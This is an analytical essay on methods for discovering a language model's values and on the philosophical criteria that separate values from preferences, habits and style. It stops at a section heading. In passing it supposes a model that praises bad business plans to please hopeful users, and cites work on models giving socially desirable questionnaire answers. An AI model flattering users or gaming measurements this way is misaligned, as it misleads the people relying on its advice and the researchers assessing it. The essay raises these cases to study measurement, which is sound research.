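# Can a Language Model's Values Be Discovered Without a Predefined List, and What Counts as a Value?

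## What does it mean to find a model's values without a list made in advance?

People ask language models for advice on questions with no single correct answer, and any recommendation puts some considerations ahead of others. Researchers who study the values of language models try to work out which considerations come first and whether they form a pattern. Most have used lists of values that psychologists drew up for humans, but some newer methods try to do without a list.

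In an invented but ordinary case, a user who has a permanent job with a pension asks a model whether to leave for a small company that may not last. The model answers that she would learn more in the new job, that people often regret the chances they passed up, and that with six months of savings she should go. The answer favours growth over security. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 5,728 real dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums and found that security frequently clashes with growth and self-actualization in the career forum.

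### One answer, scored in two ways

A top-down method fixes an organised list of values before anyone looks at the model. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is a careful example. The researchers took 104 questions that people had put to chatbots, Reddit or the newspaper advice column Dear Abby, and had GPT-4o write five answers to each. About 46 people rated each answer on a six-point scale for how similar it was to their own thoughts. They also filled in a standard questionnaire that scores a person on ten values defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. An answer became a test item for a value if its ratings had a correlation of at least 0.3 with people's scores on that value. To test a model, the researchers ask it to rate the items on the same scale. They then average its ratings for each value and subtract its average over all items.

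Under this procedure, the advice to leave the job counts towards a value such as self-direction if people who prize that value tend to agree with the advice. If agreement correlates with none of the ten values, the test excludes the advice. It can never classify the advice as "growth", because growth is not one of the ten.

A bottom-up method names values first and groups them afterwards. A labelling model, a language model that names the values in conversations, reads the advice and writes a short phrase such as "professional growth", without choosing from a predefined list. After it has labelled thousands of answers, the researchers group the phrases. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to real conversations between users and Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. Chen and colleagues also named values before grouping them, but they took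 the names from human dilemmas rather than from a model's text. GPT-4o summarised the main value behind each option in one to four words, which gave 2,288 distinct values. Three rounds of automatic grouping reduced these to four headings: Exploration & Growth, Security & Stability, Achievement & Impact, and Benevolence & Connection. The advice to our user clearly fits under one of these headings.

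The two kinds of study can give rather different results. Across 44 models, Han and colleagues found high scores for benevolence, security and self-direction, and low scores for tradition, power and achievement. Chen and colleagues asked three models to choose between the options in each dilemma, and all three put Exploration & Growth ahead of Benevolence & Connection. These findings do not flatly contradict each other, because rating one answer is a different task from choosing between two, and benevolence does not mean quite the same thing in both schemes. But it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the methods.

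Both methods find *expressed values*, the term used here for values that a reader or a labelling model identifies in a model's output. The term does not imply anything about what produces those values.

### Why the developers' intentions do not settle it

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In the first stage, a training program adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers until the model is good at predicting how a text will continue. The training text is an enormous body of mostly human writing, which includes both cautious and reckless career advice. In the second stage, the developers train the model further towards a desired character, usually that of a helpful assistant. Anthropic describes one technique for this, Constitutional AI, in which the model learns to criticise and revise its own answers using written principles. The current principles are in *Claude's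 Constitution*, a long document Anthropic published in January 2026 that describes the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the values the company aims for, and the model's actual values may differ, so reading the document is not enough to find them. Anthropic writes there that its training methods "remain imperfect and imprecise" and that various aspects of Claude's character will probably not fit the description. In a separate post on Claude's character, the company wrote that models pick up biases and opinions during training "both intentionally and inadvertently". Even with better training, general principles about care and good judgment would leave open how much a pension should weigh against a chance to learn, and millions of conversations depend on details of that kind.

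Anthropic's July 2026 study, *Claude's values across models and languages*, found that the values Claude expresses vary with the model version and the language of the conversation, in ways the company had not deliberately chosen. Claude's answers leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigor in English and Russian. Someone who asks about a business plan in Hindi may therefore get a different impression of its quality from someone who asks about the same plan in Russian. So somebody has to examine the outputs to find which values the model expresses, and that again requires choosing a method.

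### The lists that researchers most often impose

The American psychologist Milton Rokeach published a survey of 36 values in 1973. Eighteen are terminal values (desirable end states), such as freedom, wisdom and family security, and eighteen are instrumental values (desirable ways of acting), such as honest, logical and obedient. Respondents rank them by importance. Rokeach had no theory from which to derive the list. According to Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, Rokeach gathered values from the literature, interviews in Michigan and words for personality traits, then removed as much overlap as possible. The list therefore began as something close to a bottom-up inventory, but later researchers used it top-down by applying it ready-made to new subjects.

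A scorer with Rokeach's list could file the advice to our user under "a sense of accomplishment", "an exciting life" or "independent", and the rejected option under "family security" or "a comfortable life", but none of these labels quite matches growth or job security. A teaching version of the *Rokeach Values Survey* includes a warning that its two columns do not cover the full range of values and that a different list might change a person's findings.

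Rokeach had an inventory of values, but Schwartz wanted a theory. He defined values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. Philosophers have other definitions, some much more demanding. Schwartz then derived ten types of values from three requirements that every human group must meet: the needs of individuals as biological organisms, the coordination of social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. The table lists the ten types in their order around his circle, so the type in the last row is next to the type in the first.

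| Value | What it aims at | Region of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
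| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts likely to upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of a culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature | Self-transcendence |

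The circle is the substantive part of the theory. Neighbouring values share a motive, so a person can usually pursue both at once, while values on opposite sides conflict. Openness to change therefore conflicts with conservation, and self-enhancement with self-transcendence. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* gives the example of a challenging job offer, which is likely to attract people who value stimulation but may look threatening to people who value security. The paper reports evidence for this structure from samples in 67 nations, which is a great deal of support for a claim about how human priorities are related.

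The division into ten values is less well supported than the circle. Schwartz treated the motives as a continuum and called the borders between types "conceptually convenient decisions". *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, a later paper by Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, divided the same continuum into 19 values. Researchers also build the types into the questionnaires. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents read short descriptions of people and their goals and rate how much each person resembles them. The researchers decide beforehand which value each description measures.

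Moral Foundations Theory is narrower because it covers only moral judgment. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, lists its six categories: care against harm, fairness against cheating, loyalty against betrayal, authority against subversion, sanctity against degradation and, a later addition, liberty against oppression. The theory classes care, fairness and liberty as "individualizing" foundations, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as "binding" foundations, which hold groups together. This grouping is in some doubt even for humans, as *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites recent psychological work in which an earlier, five-foundation version of the split is not stable across cultures. The theory hardly applies to the user with the job offer, because leaving a secure post wrongs nobody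 in particular. A study that used only these categories might record that the answer expressed no value.

The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) names Schwartz's theory as the value theory that researchers most often apply to language models. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) uses Schwartz's circle as the main basis of a new test and adds Moral Foundations Theory to widen its coverage. A shared list lets researchers compare models with one another and with decades of human data, which a fresh list for every study would not. But Schwartz's list may not fit language models, because he derived his types partly from the needs of biological organisms.

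### How the grouping works

Bottom-up studies need a way to group thousands of phrases under a handful of headings. Many begin by turning each phrase into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text, with similar lists for texts used in similar ways. The list for "stability" would be closer to the list for "security" than to the list for "playfulness".

*Clustering* then sorts the items into groups by a chosen measure of similarity. In k-means, a common method, the researcher first picks the number of groups, k. The program places k centres among the embedded phrases, assigns each phrase to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average position of its phrases. It repeats the last two steps until little changes. Chen and colleagues ran k-means in successive rounds, had GPT-4o name each group, and set the number of top-level groups to four.

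The other route ignores what the phrases mean and looks at which of them turn up together. A *factor*, or value axis, is a dimension computed from that pattern. In Anthropic's study of models and languages, a labelling model marked each of 339 values as present or absent in every conversation. Answers that it marked as warm were often also encouraging and positive, and less often rigorous or accurate, so a single line from warmth to rigor could stand in for many separate columns of data. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, state the general idea as an equation:

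X = FΛᵀ + ε

Here X holds every subject's measured score on every specific value, F holds each subject's position on a few factors, Λ (the "loadings") records how strongly each specific value is associated with each factor, and ε is the part of the scores that the factors don't explain. The subjects were 33 models, each under 21 different prompts, and the analysis produced five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality.

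The two routes can give different results for the same pair of values. "Growth" and "security" might be fairly close in an embedding, since people who write about careers use the two words together, but they might fall at opposite ends of a factor if answers that express one tend not to express the other.

### Two questions

When a study sorts a model's values into groups, the grouping may come from the values themselves or from the method. Huang and colleagues arranged Claude's expressed values under five top-level headings, with 266 small groups at a lower level. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) sorted the same 266 groups with a different measure of similarity, drawn from a different model, and obtained four categories: attunement, rigor, stewardship and integrity. The two schemes match only in part, so at least some of the divisions came from the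 methods. The values may still have a structure of their own, since two reasonable methods can divide the same structure differently.

The groups might reflect *surface regularities* rather than values. These are recurring patterns in outputs that come from style, task, user, question format or measurement. For example, *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that clusters of a model's internal states separated yes/no questions from open-ended ones. The advice to take the new job could also be a surface regularity. Perhaps the model was trained to sound encouraging, and it praises growth when it encourages someone who is already thinking of leaving.

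Psychologists treat this second question as one of *construct validity*, the degree to which a measurement captures the property it is named after. For example, a mathematics test made of long word problems may largely measure reading. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) distinguishes several checks for models. Convergent validity requires that different measures of the same property agree, and discriminant validity requires that measures of different properties diverge. Predictive validity requires that scores can be used to predict something else. In that study, external validity requires that the patterns in models' responses match those in people's. The discriminant check would matter most for the job advice, because a score for valuing growth ought to differ from a score for being upbeat.

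Top-down methods face the same problem. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) argues that researchers cannot assume a human trait exists in a model, and may at most look for a computational pattern that plays a comparable role. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) adds that the standard questions make it obvious what they measure, so a model can recognise this and give the socially desirable answer.

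Labels that readers assign are also open to doubt. Han and colleagues took texts from two older collections, one labelled by people and one by a model, and checked whether the people who agreed with each text were those who held the labelled value. The labels passed this test for 5% of the items in one collection and 10% in the other. The test is demanding, since a text can express security without appealing especially to people who prize it. Still, the results are a reason not to infer that whoever produced a text holds a value just because a reader sees that value in it.

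Whether a model's values can be found without a predefined list is a separate question from what counts as a value. Schwartz's ten types, which are a predefined list, might sort a model's genuine values, though clumsily. A grouping found without such a list might be real but consist of tones of voice rather than values.

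## What makes something a value and not only a preference, a habit or a style?

Suppose a model regularly adds safety warnings to its answers. A user who asks how to get mould off her bathroom wall gets a product recommendation, followed by advice to open a window and never mix bleach with ammonia. Answers about ladders, fasting and old wiring end with similar warnings. A labelling model would probably label all of these answers "user safety", which makes user safety an expressed value, but the warnings could have several sources. Something in the model may track danger to users and steer its answers accordingly. The warnings may also be a stock ending that the model picked up in training, or the company that runs the service may have instructed the model to include them.

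Economists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about what separates a value from a preference or a habit, and each definition requires different evidence about the warnings.

### What choices reveal

The least demanding account comes from economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer behaviour that used only people's purchases and made no claims about their thoughts or feelings. If a shopper buys basket x when she could have afforded basket y, her choice reveals a preference for x over y. The theory then requires her to be consistent: she may buy y on another day only if x has become too expensive for her. With p for the prices on the day she buys x, q for the prices on the day she buys y, and p·y for the cost of basket y at prices p, the condition is:

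if p·y ≤ p·x, then q·x > q·y

A model has no budget in the ordinary sense and could have written almost anything, so a warning at the end of a long answer reveals very little about its preferences. Samuelson's method requires choices in which the warning displaces something else. A researcher could limit the answer to forty words, leaving room for either the warning about ammonia or a tip on stopping the mould from coming back. If the model kept choosing the warning, and did not reverse that choice when the researcher changed the limit or the alternatives, it would have a revealed preference for warnings.

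This is a sensible minimum, but it is too broad. A taste for strawberry ice cream also satisfies it, and few people would call that a value.

Consistent choices also don't show why the agent made them. Economists can describe a consistent chooser with a *utility function*, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, a paper on the ethics of the philosopher David Lewis, points out that a vast range of behaviour fits some utility function, whether or not the function has much to do with the agent's psychology. His example is a soldier whose captain orders her to climb a hill and plant a flag. She does it because she wants to follow orders, not because she cares about flags on hills. An observer who didn't know about the order might think she likes flags. Similarly, if the model gives the warnings only because the company instructed it to, they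 are evidence of compliance, and they should stop once the company deletes the instruction.

### Standards that hold across situations

Rokeach treated values as standards that guide what a person does. Huang and colleagues report that he also thought values become most apparent when they conflict or are challenged. It would therefore help to know how the model responds if the user says she is a chemist and wants the cleaning instructions without the safety advice. If the model complies, it may still hold safety as a standard but rank respect for her wishes above a small reduction in risk. Rokeach asked people to rank their values, and a value in the middle of a ranking will often give way to another. It would be stronger evidence of a value if the model dropped trivial warnings on request but kept grave ones, because a fixed habit would not produce that difference.

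Schwartz required values to hold across situations, which separates them from attitudes to one kind of thing, such as a dislike of bleach. By this standard, a model that values users' safety should show the same concern in tasks where nobody expects a warning. It might include water stops in a hiking plan, or leave nuts out of a menu for a guest with a nut allergy, without giving any warning. Repeating the same wording everywhere, such as advice to consult a professional even after a limerick, would be evidence of a habit rather than a value.

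Not everyone accepts Schwartz's requirement that a value hold across situations. Huang and colleagues cite the view that values are often contextual and take shape in particular choices. Their taxonomy contains "patient autonomy" in healthcare, "learner autonomy" in education and "team autonomy" at work. Each of these labels applies to only one kind of situation, whereas "autonomy" could apply to all of them. So whether a value meets the requirement depends partly on how specifically researchers name it, and in a bottom-up study the clustering largely determines how specific the names are.

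### Valuing and wanting

In *Free Agency*, a philosophical essay on what it takes to act freely, Watson (1975) separates valuing something from merely wanting it. He gives the example of a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racket. The player wants to injure his opponent but assigns no value to the injury, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh.

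Watson insists that the difference between valuing something and only wanting it lies in where the want comes from and what role it plays among a person's other desires and ends, not in what the person wants. If he is right, a complete list of what a model's answers favour would still not show which of those things are values.

Watson's discussion of upbringing comes closest to the case of a trained model. A man who was brought up to think that divorce is always wrong may recoil from it even when he sees no reason to stay married. He may call divorce wicked and feel guilty at the thought of it. Watson denies that this man values staying married, because his aversion does not depend on his judgment. Training could similarly leave a model with a strong tendency to give warnings in caring language. Something produced by training could still be a value, because upbringing shapes people's considered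 judgments as well as their reflexes, and Watson's objection applies only to attitudes that those judgments do not support.

For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would put forward, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good and defensible life. He calls these her valuational system. Combined with her factual beliefs, they yield judgments about what to do, all things considered. Her motivational system is whatever actually moves her to act. The two systems can differ, but only to a limited extent. If an alleged value never inclined her to act in suitable circumstances, that would disconfirm the claim that she held it.

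Watson would count the warnings as a sign of valuing only if the model had a judgment about when a warning is worth giving, and there was evidence that this judgment controls the warnings. A researcher might ask the model, in a separate conversation, whether a professional chef needs to hear that pans get hot. If the model answers no and then warns a chef anyway, the warning resembles the aversion to divorce. If its warnings follow its judgments across many cases, valuing becomes more plausible. This would hardly be conclusive, since training also produces the model's statements about warnings and may have produced two habits that match.

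Watson expected the distinction to be hard to draw in behavioural terms. He noted that a strong desire, like drugs or alcohol, can affect a person's evaluations while it lasts. A *persona*, the character a model presents in a conversation, could have a similar effect. A model told by a user to play an anxious safety officer may endorse every warning until the role ends, so it is not obvious what would count as a cool moment for a model.

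Harry Frankfurt had offered a different account in 1971. He distinguished first-order desires, such as a desire for heroin, from second-order desires, which are desires about desires. A person has a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. Frankfurt called a being with no second-order volitions a wanton. On his account, a model's tendency to warn would count as a value only if the model also favoured that tendency over competing ones. A researcher could test this by asking the model to write guidelines for its future answers and checking whether they require the warnings even under pressure to be brief.

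Watson replied that second-order volitions are just more desires. They join the conflict among a person's other desires, and the person might not care which of them wins. Frankfurt had anticipated the problem and answered that a decisive commitment to one desire ends the series of higher-order desires, but Watson found this arbitrary. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects in a similar way that Watson gives no criteria for showing that a person's "rational" values really are rational, and so only moves the regress from desires to values. Both objections seem fair, and they matter in practice for research on models. When a model endorses its own warnings, the endorsement is one more piece of behaviour that needs explaining as much as the warnings do.

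Lewis also used desires about desires, but to define values themselves. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1999; first published in 1989) defines values as exactly those things of the right kind that we would tend to value under ideal conditions. Nolan explains that valuing a thing here means desiring to desire it, and that the ideal conditions involve being able to imagine the thing properly. Research on a model's values needs only the definition of valuing, since whether user safety really is valuable is a separate question.

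On that definition, how often a model warns people doesn't establish whether it values safety. Someone who has no desire to exercise but wishes she had one values exercise in Lewis's sense, and a model could likewise value safety but seldom warn anyone. But desiring to desire something seems too generous a standard by itself. Frankfurt described a man who is curious about addiction and wants to experience a desire for heroin, without wanting to act on it. It would be strange to conclude that he values heroin.

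### A pattern of attitudes and reasons

In *Equality and Tradition* (2010), Scheffler distinguishes valuing something from wanting it and from wanting to want it. On his account, someone who values a thing believes it is worthwhile, is open to various emotions about it, regards those emotions as fitting, and treats facts about it as reasons for action.

Elizabeth Anderson defended a related view in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). She argued that to value something is to have a complex of favourable attitudes towards it, governed by standards for perception, emotion, deliberation, desire and conduct. Parents who are proud of their children's successes but indifferent when the children are in danger cannot properly claim to value their children, even if the pride is real and frequent, because they lack the other attitudes that valuing them requires.

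Anderson and Scheffler would therefore look for several kinds of response. Suppose the user writes back that she has already mixed the bleach with ammonia and is coughing. A model that values her safety should drop the subject of mould, tell her to get into fresh air and call for help, and perhaps ask whether anyone else is in the flat. A model with only a stock ending would repeat it much as before. Researchers can observe whether a model treats her cough as a reason to change its response. Whether it could also have the emotions that both philosophers include in valuing depends on wider theories of whether machines have attitudes.

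Anderson also argued that goods differ in how we should value them, not only in how much. Most value scores measure only how much a model values something, so a model that respects a user's decisions and one that fusses over her might get the same high score for "care".

### Two working definitions for language models

Huang and colleagues note that philosophers have no agreed definition of values, and they pragmatically define a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response to a subjective question. "Normative" here means concerned with what is good or what someone should do. Elsewhere they define a value as a normative consideration that *guides* how a model reasons about or settles on a response. This is a stronger claim, because a consideration can appear to guide an answer without doing so. Their method supports only the weaker claim, because they judge from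 visible patterns in the responses, and they acknowledge that conversations alone cannot fully determine underlying values.

The paper draws on Samuelson, Rokeach and Anderson, but its definition is easier to satisfy than any of theirs. The labelling model records a value when Claude endorses something the user values and helps them achieve it, introduces a new consideration, or implies a value by redirecting a request. A single warning about ammonia would count as expressing a value. Human reviewers judged that the extracted values accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time. This is good evidence that the labels describe the text, but it doesn't show what produced the text.

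The study also shows how much a definition can change the count. To protect privacy, the researchers recorded only the values that users stated outright, but for Claude they recorded implied values too. They found an average of 4.0 values per conversation for Claude and 1.48 for users. Claude expressed no value in 1.4% of conversations, compared with 54.9% for users. The researchers attribute the gap to the different rules, so it isn't evidence that Claude has more values than the people who talk to it.

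*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher standard, defining a model's values as the "latent and stable preference structure" that its subjective judgments reflect across diverse contexts. "Latent" means that researchers have to infer the structure from the model's answers. A "stable" structure can still produce different answers each time. Zhang and colleagues describe answers that vary from one run to the next around a centre that resists correction, so they represent each model by a distribution of answers.

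The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data. Suppose a model has 1,000 conversations about household jobs. In 500, users ask an ordinary question, and the model includes a warning in 390 of its answers. In the other 500, users ask for the same information as a checklist, and the model includes a warning in 10. Under Huang and colleagues' definition, user safety is a value in all 400 answers that contain a warning. At 40%, it would be more common than any value in their real data, where helpfulness ranked first at 23.4%. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, there may be no value, because the danger is the same in both sets and only the format differs.

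Any set of numbers has an average, so the model's 40% average is evidence of a value only if it stays roughly the same when the mix of contexts changes. It would fall if the researcher added more checklists, so it doesn't show that the model has a stable centre.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models do have values in their sense. Their main evidence comes from 150,000 queries to each of 106 models across 625 scenarios. They placed the answers on Schwartz's ten dimensions, so part of the structure was set in advance. They also make a less convincing argument from emoji prediction. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predicted emojis five times per query and gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the queries, but their consistency still exceeded their accuracy by 0.39 and 0.53 respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers take this as a sign that the models tend towards fixed stances.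 However, a repeated mistake about an emoji is a bias in prediction, which is weak evidence of what a model favours.

Huang and colleagues measured the stability of values, though they did not require it. For each value they computed the coefficient of variation across tasks, which is the standard deviation of its frequency divided by the mean, so a lower number indicates a steadier value. The steadiest were transparency (1.23), helpfulness (1.30) and thoroughness (1.42), which means that even transparency's frequency had a standard deviation larger than its mean.

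A label can have a high coefficient just because it is rare. If a label occurs at random, an average of m times per task, its coefficient is about 1/√m, so a label that occurs once every four tasks on average has a coefficient of about 2. Three-quarters of Claude's values occurred less than 0.04% of the time, so for much of the list, a high coefficient doesn't show whether a value is unstable or just rare.

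A study that strictly required stability might also keep a style and discard a value. Thoroughness is among the most stable labels, but it describes how an assistant writes and could easily be a house style. "Harm prevention" looks much more like a value, yet it emerged mainly when Claude resisted a user.

### Five tests and the explanations they rule out

The definitions suggest five tests for a pattern such as the warnings.

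A pattern is unlikely to be only a matter of style if a model follows it even when doing so means giving up something else. A warning at the end of a long answer may be only style, but a warning that uses up the last words of a tight limit displaces something useful. What the model gives up must be something it tends to pursue, such as brevity or the user's approval. Compulsions can also pass this test. A kleptomaniac may risk prison to steal a lipstick, although on Watson's account the desire to steal operates independently of any judgment that stealing is worthwhile.

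Researchers can also check whether the pattern *fits with the model's other choices*. Warnings triggered by particular words would fit poorly, since the model might warn about bleach but then help a user place a heater beside the curtains without comment. Preferences created by the question format would also fail, because a model that always picks the first option contradicts itself when the researcher reverses the order. How much fit to expect is debatable. Watson was inclined to think that a person with severely split standpoints has no standpoint. Nolan reports that Lewis thought values conflict so deeply that even God could not pursue some without betraying others. A model could therefore value both safety and a user's freedom to take risks, and still handle some conflicts between them inconsistently.

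If the concern *holds across situations*, the task, wording, persona or user is less likely to explain it. A user who mentions her toddler, for example, may prompt the model to talk about safety when it otherwise wouldn't. Huang and colleagues found that Claude expressed the same value as the user in 20.1% of the supportive exchanges in which the user had expressed one. Researchers should vary things that don't affect the danger, such as the checklist format, and also vary the danger itself, to rule out a model that gives warnings even about harmless things like soap.

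Researchers can test a supposed value by checking whether it predicts what the model does in new cases. Without this test, someone who has already read the answers can nearly always find a value word that fits them. The test also guards against groupings that fit one set of conversations by chance or reflect the habits of the labelling model. For example, a researcher might predict in advance that a model that values user safety will suggest a rest stop in an untried task, planning a long drive home after a night shift. If the model only had a habit of using a stock phrase in answers to household questions, the researcher would have no reason to expect that suggestion.

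A *causal basis in the model* is the hardest of the five to establish. It requires an internal state that responds to danger and contributes to several related behaviours, which change when researchers alter the state. Showing that the model's internal numbers produced a warning is not enough, since they produce every word it writes. Finding such a state would rule out the possibility that the warning is a stock phrase unconnected to danger, or that the value exists only in the reader's interpretation. Researchers would still have to test the model without the company's instruction to warn people, because that instruction could create such a state for as long as it remained in place.

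The table shows how far each account makes these results a condition of having a value. None of the accounts includes prediction in its definition, but several of the definitions imply it, since a standard or a stable structure should also show up in choices that nobody has observed yet.

| Test | Required or clearly implied | Required in a weaker form | Not required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guides choice at a cost | Samuelson, Rokeach, Schwartz | Watson, Anderson, Scheffler | Frankfurt, Lewis, Huang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues |
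| Fits with other choices | Samuelson, Schwartz, Zhang and colleagues | Rokeach, Watson, Anderson, Scheffler | Frankfurt, Lewis, Huang and colleagues |
| Holds across situations | Rokeach, Schwartz, Zhang and colleagues | Watson, Anderson, Scheffler | Samuelson, Frankfurt, Lewis, Huang and colleagues |
| Predicts new cases | Rokeach, Schwartz, Zhang and colleagues | Samuelson, Watson, Anderson, Scheffler | Frankfurt, Lewis, Huang and colleagues |
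| Has a causal basis in the model | Watson, Frankfurt, Lewis, Anderson, Scheffler, Zhang and colleagues | Rokeach, Schwartz | Samuelson, Huang and colleagues |

A failed test can therefore mean different things. If the warnings disappeared from checklists, Schwartz would have reason to deny that the model values safety. Watson could say that the model still values safety but something about checklists keeps the value from affecting the answer, much as a weak-willed person can fail to do what she thinks best. He would then need independent evidence of the value, because otherwise anyone could excuse any failure this way.

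## Can a language model have values, and what exactly would have them?

Watson and Frankfurt disagreed about which of a person's desires express her values, but both could assume that people have desires. Anyone who applies their definitions to a language model has to show that the model has desires.

Suppose a user tells a model that she has quit her job and asks whether the figures in her business plan add up. The model replies that she has counted a bank loan as income and that the company would lose money every month. If the model answers most users this frankly, a second model that labels its responses will record "honesty" thousands of times, and honesty will be one of the first model's expressed values. Whether the first model itself values honesty depends on what it takes to have attitudes such as beliefs and desires. Philosophers have several theories of this, and each makes different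 evidence relevant.

### Having the right tendencies

Dispositionalists hold that to have an attitude is to have the right tendencies. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) quotes Robert Stalnaker's version, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On this view, a model would want its users to know the truth if it tended to act in ways that would leave them correctly informed if its beliefs were true. It does not matter how the model acquired that tendency.

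A model's beliefs affect what its answers show about its values. Suppose the model tells a user that a grant scheme is still open when the scheme closed last year. If the model's training text ended before the closure, this is an honest mistake. But if the model gives the correct closing date in other conversations, the answer looks more like flattery. So a researcher can't measure honesty by counting false statements. She has to work out the model's beliefs and desires together, and a single answer never settles both. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), which discusses agents that run on language models, therefore requires dispositionalists to check the agent's total set of behavioural dispositions.

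Some dispositionalists, such as Eric Schwitzgebel, count feelings and patterns of thought as well as behaviour among the relevant dispositions. Schwitzgebel also allows that someone may fit the typical profile of a belief only in part, and so be somewhere between believing and not believing. A similar profile for honesty might include feeling uneasy about lying as well as speaking truthfully. A model might speak truthfully without anyone knowing whether it feels that unease. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that Schwitzgebel's changes do not rescue dispositionalism.

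Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend desires in language models with a similar list. As Friedman and Duede (2026) explain in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, the list has eight features, and a system needs enough of them, but not all, to have desires. The features include acting to bring the desired thing about, taking pleasure in it, believing that it is good, and paying attention to information about it. Researchers could test whether a model pays attention to an accounting error when the user has asked only about spelling, but they have no comparable test for pleasure.

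### Being well explained by an attitude

Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has an attitude if and only if the hypothesis that it has the attitude explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), say a good explanation should be accurate and make predictions that cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to derive. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground has little predictive power, because there is no independent way to specify when an apple wants this. Saying that a person wants coffee is much more useful, because it lets us predict that she will stop after a few cups and may want more tomorrow, which nobody could in practice work out from atomic physics.

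Our model might want users to know the truth, or it might want to please them. Both hypotheses predict criticism when a user has asked for a tough review. They make different predictions about the business plan, because someone who has already left her job presumably hopes for good news. If the model keeps pointing out errors in such cases, the honesty hypothesis predicts its behavior better, and an interpretationist has reason to say that the model really does want users to know the truth. If it praises bad plans whenever the user sounds hopeful, the hypothesis that it wants to please users predicts its behavior better.

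Interpretationists judge whether a system has beliefs by how well attributing them predicts its behavior, not by users' impressions. Lederman and Mahowald imagine someone who talks for an hour to ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, and comes away convinced that it has beliefs. He would be wrong, because treating ELIZA as a lookup table predicts its mistakes better. Modern models are harder to explain without attributing beliefs. If a user tells one that Lu is a professor of French history, it may then say that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. Attributing a belief about Lu makes these answers easy to predict, while a full account of the model's calculations would be unmanageable. A system can have beliefs and still be somewhat inconsistent, just as people make slips of the tongue. But if a model gave radically inconsistent answers about everything, interpretationists would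 deny that it had any beliefs.

The difference from dispositionalism is small. According to *AI Wellbeing*, interpretationists and those dispositionalists who look only at behaviour mostly differ in emphasis.

### An argument from invented names

A rival explanation is that a model transmits what people have written, as a library or a photocopier does. The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls language models a "cultural technology" in this sense. Any honesty in the frank advice about the loan would then belong to the people whose writing the model transmits.

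Lederman and Mahowald first defend this comparison by arguing that even a new sentence can inherit its meaning from the training text, because the model takes its words from that text and reliably arranges them as intelligibly as people do. They then raise a problem about names. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for the person and state some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who had attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, belonged to the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name apparently refers to Robespierre, but if the model did the task properly, nobody in its training data had used the name for him. According to a standard theory from the philosopher Saul Kripke, introducing a name requires intending to refer to someone with it, so somebody must have had that intention.

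Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people who might have supplied it:

- The people who rated the model's answers during training. But models that nobody has trained on ratings could probably do the task too.
- The developers. The maker of a precise thermometer intends its readings to refer to temperatures, including ones nobody has thought about, and developers might have a similarly general intention. But a team could build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, and its invented names would seem just as meaningful.
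- The user. But a random process could produce the same prompt by chance.
- The reader. But if readers could supply the meaning, a frog whose croak sounded like "rain" before wet weather would be speaking English.

The problem disappears if the model has intentions of its own, so Lederman and Mahowald count the case as some evidence that it does. Others resist this conclusion. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends the idea that a model's names can refer because of the intentions behind its design. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* denies that models can have the right kind of intentions and accepts that their text has no literal meaning. Lederman and Mahowald also have some sympathy for a compromise in which most of a model's text is meaningful but its invented names are not.

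Even if the argument succeeds, it supports only a modest conclusion, because intending to call Robespierre "Marion Starlight" for one paragraph is very different from valuing honesty. But it would remove the general objection that a language model can't have attitudes of any kind.

### When a pattern is more than the observer's choice

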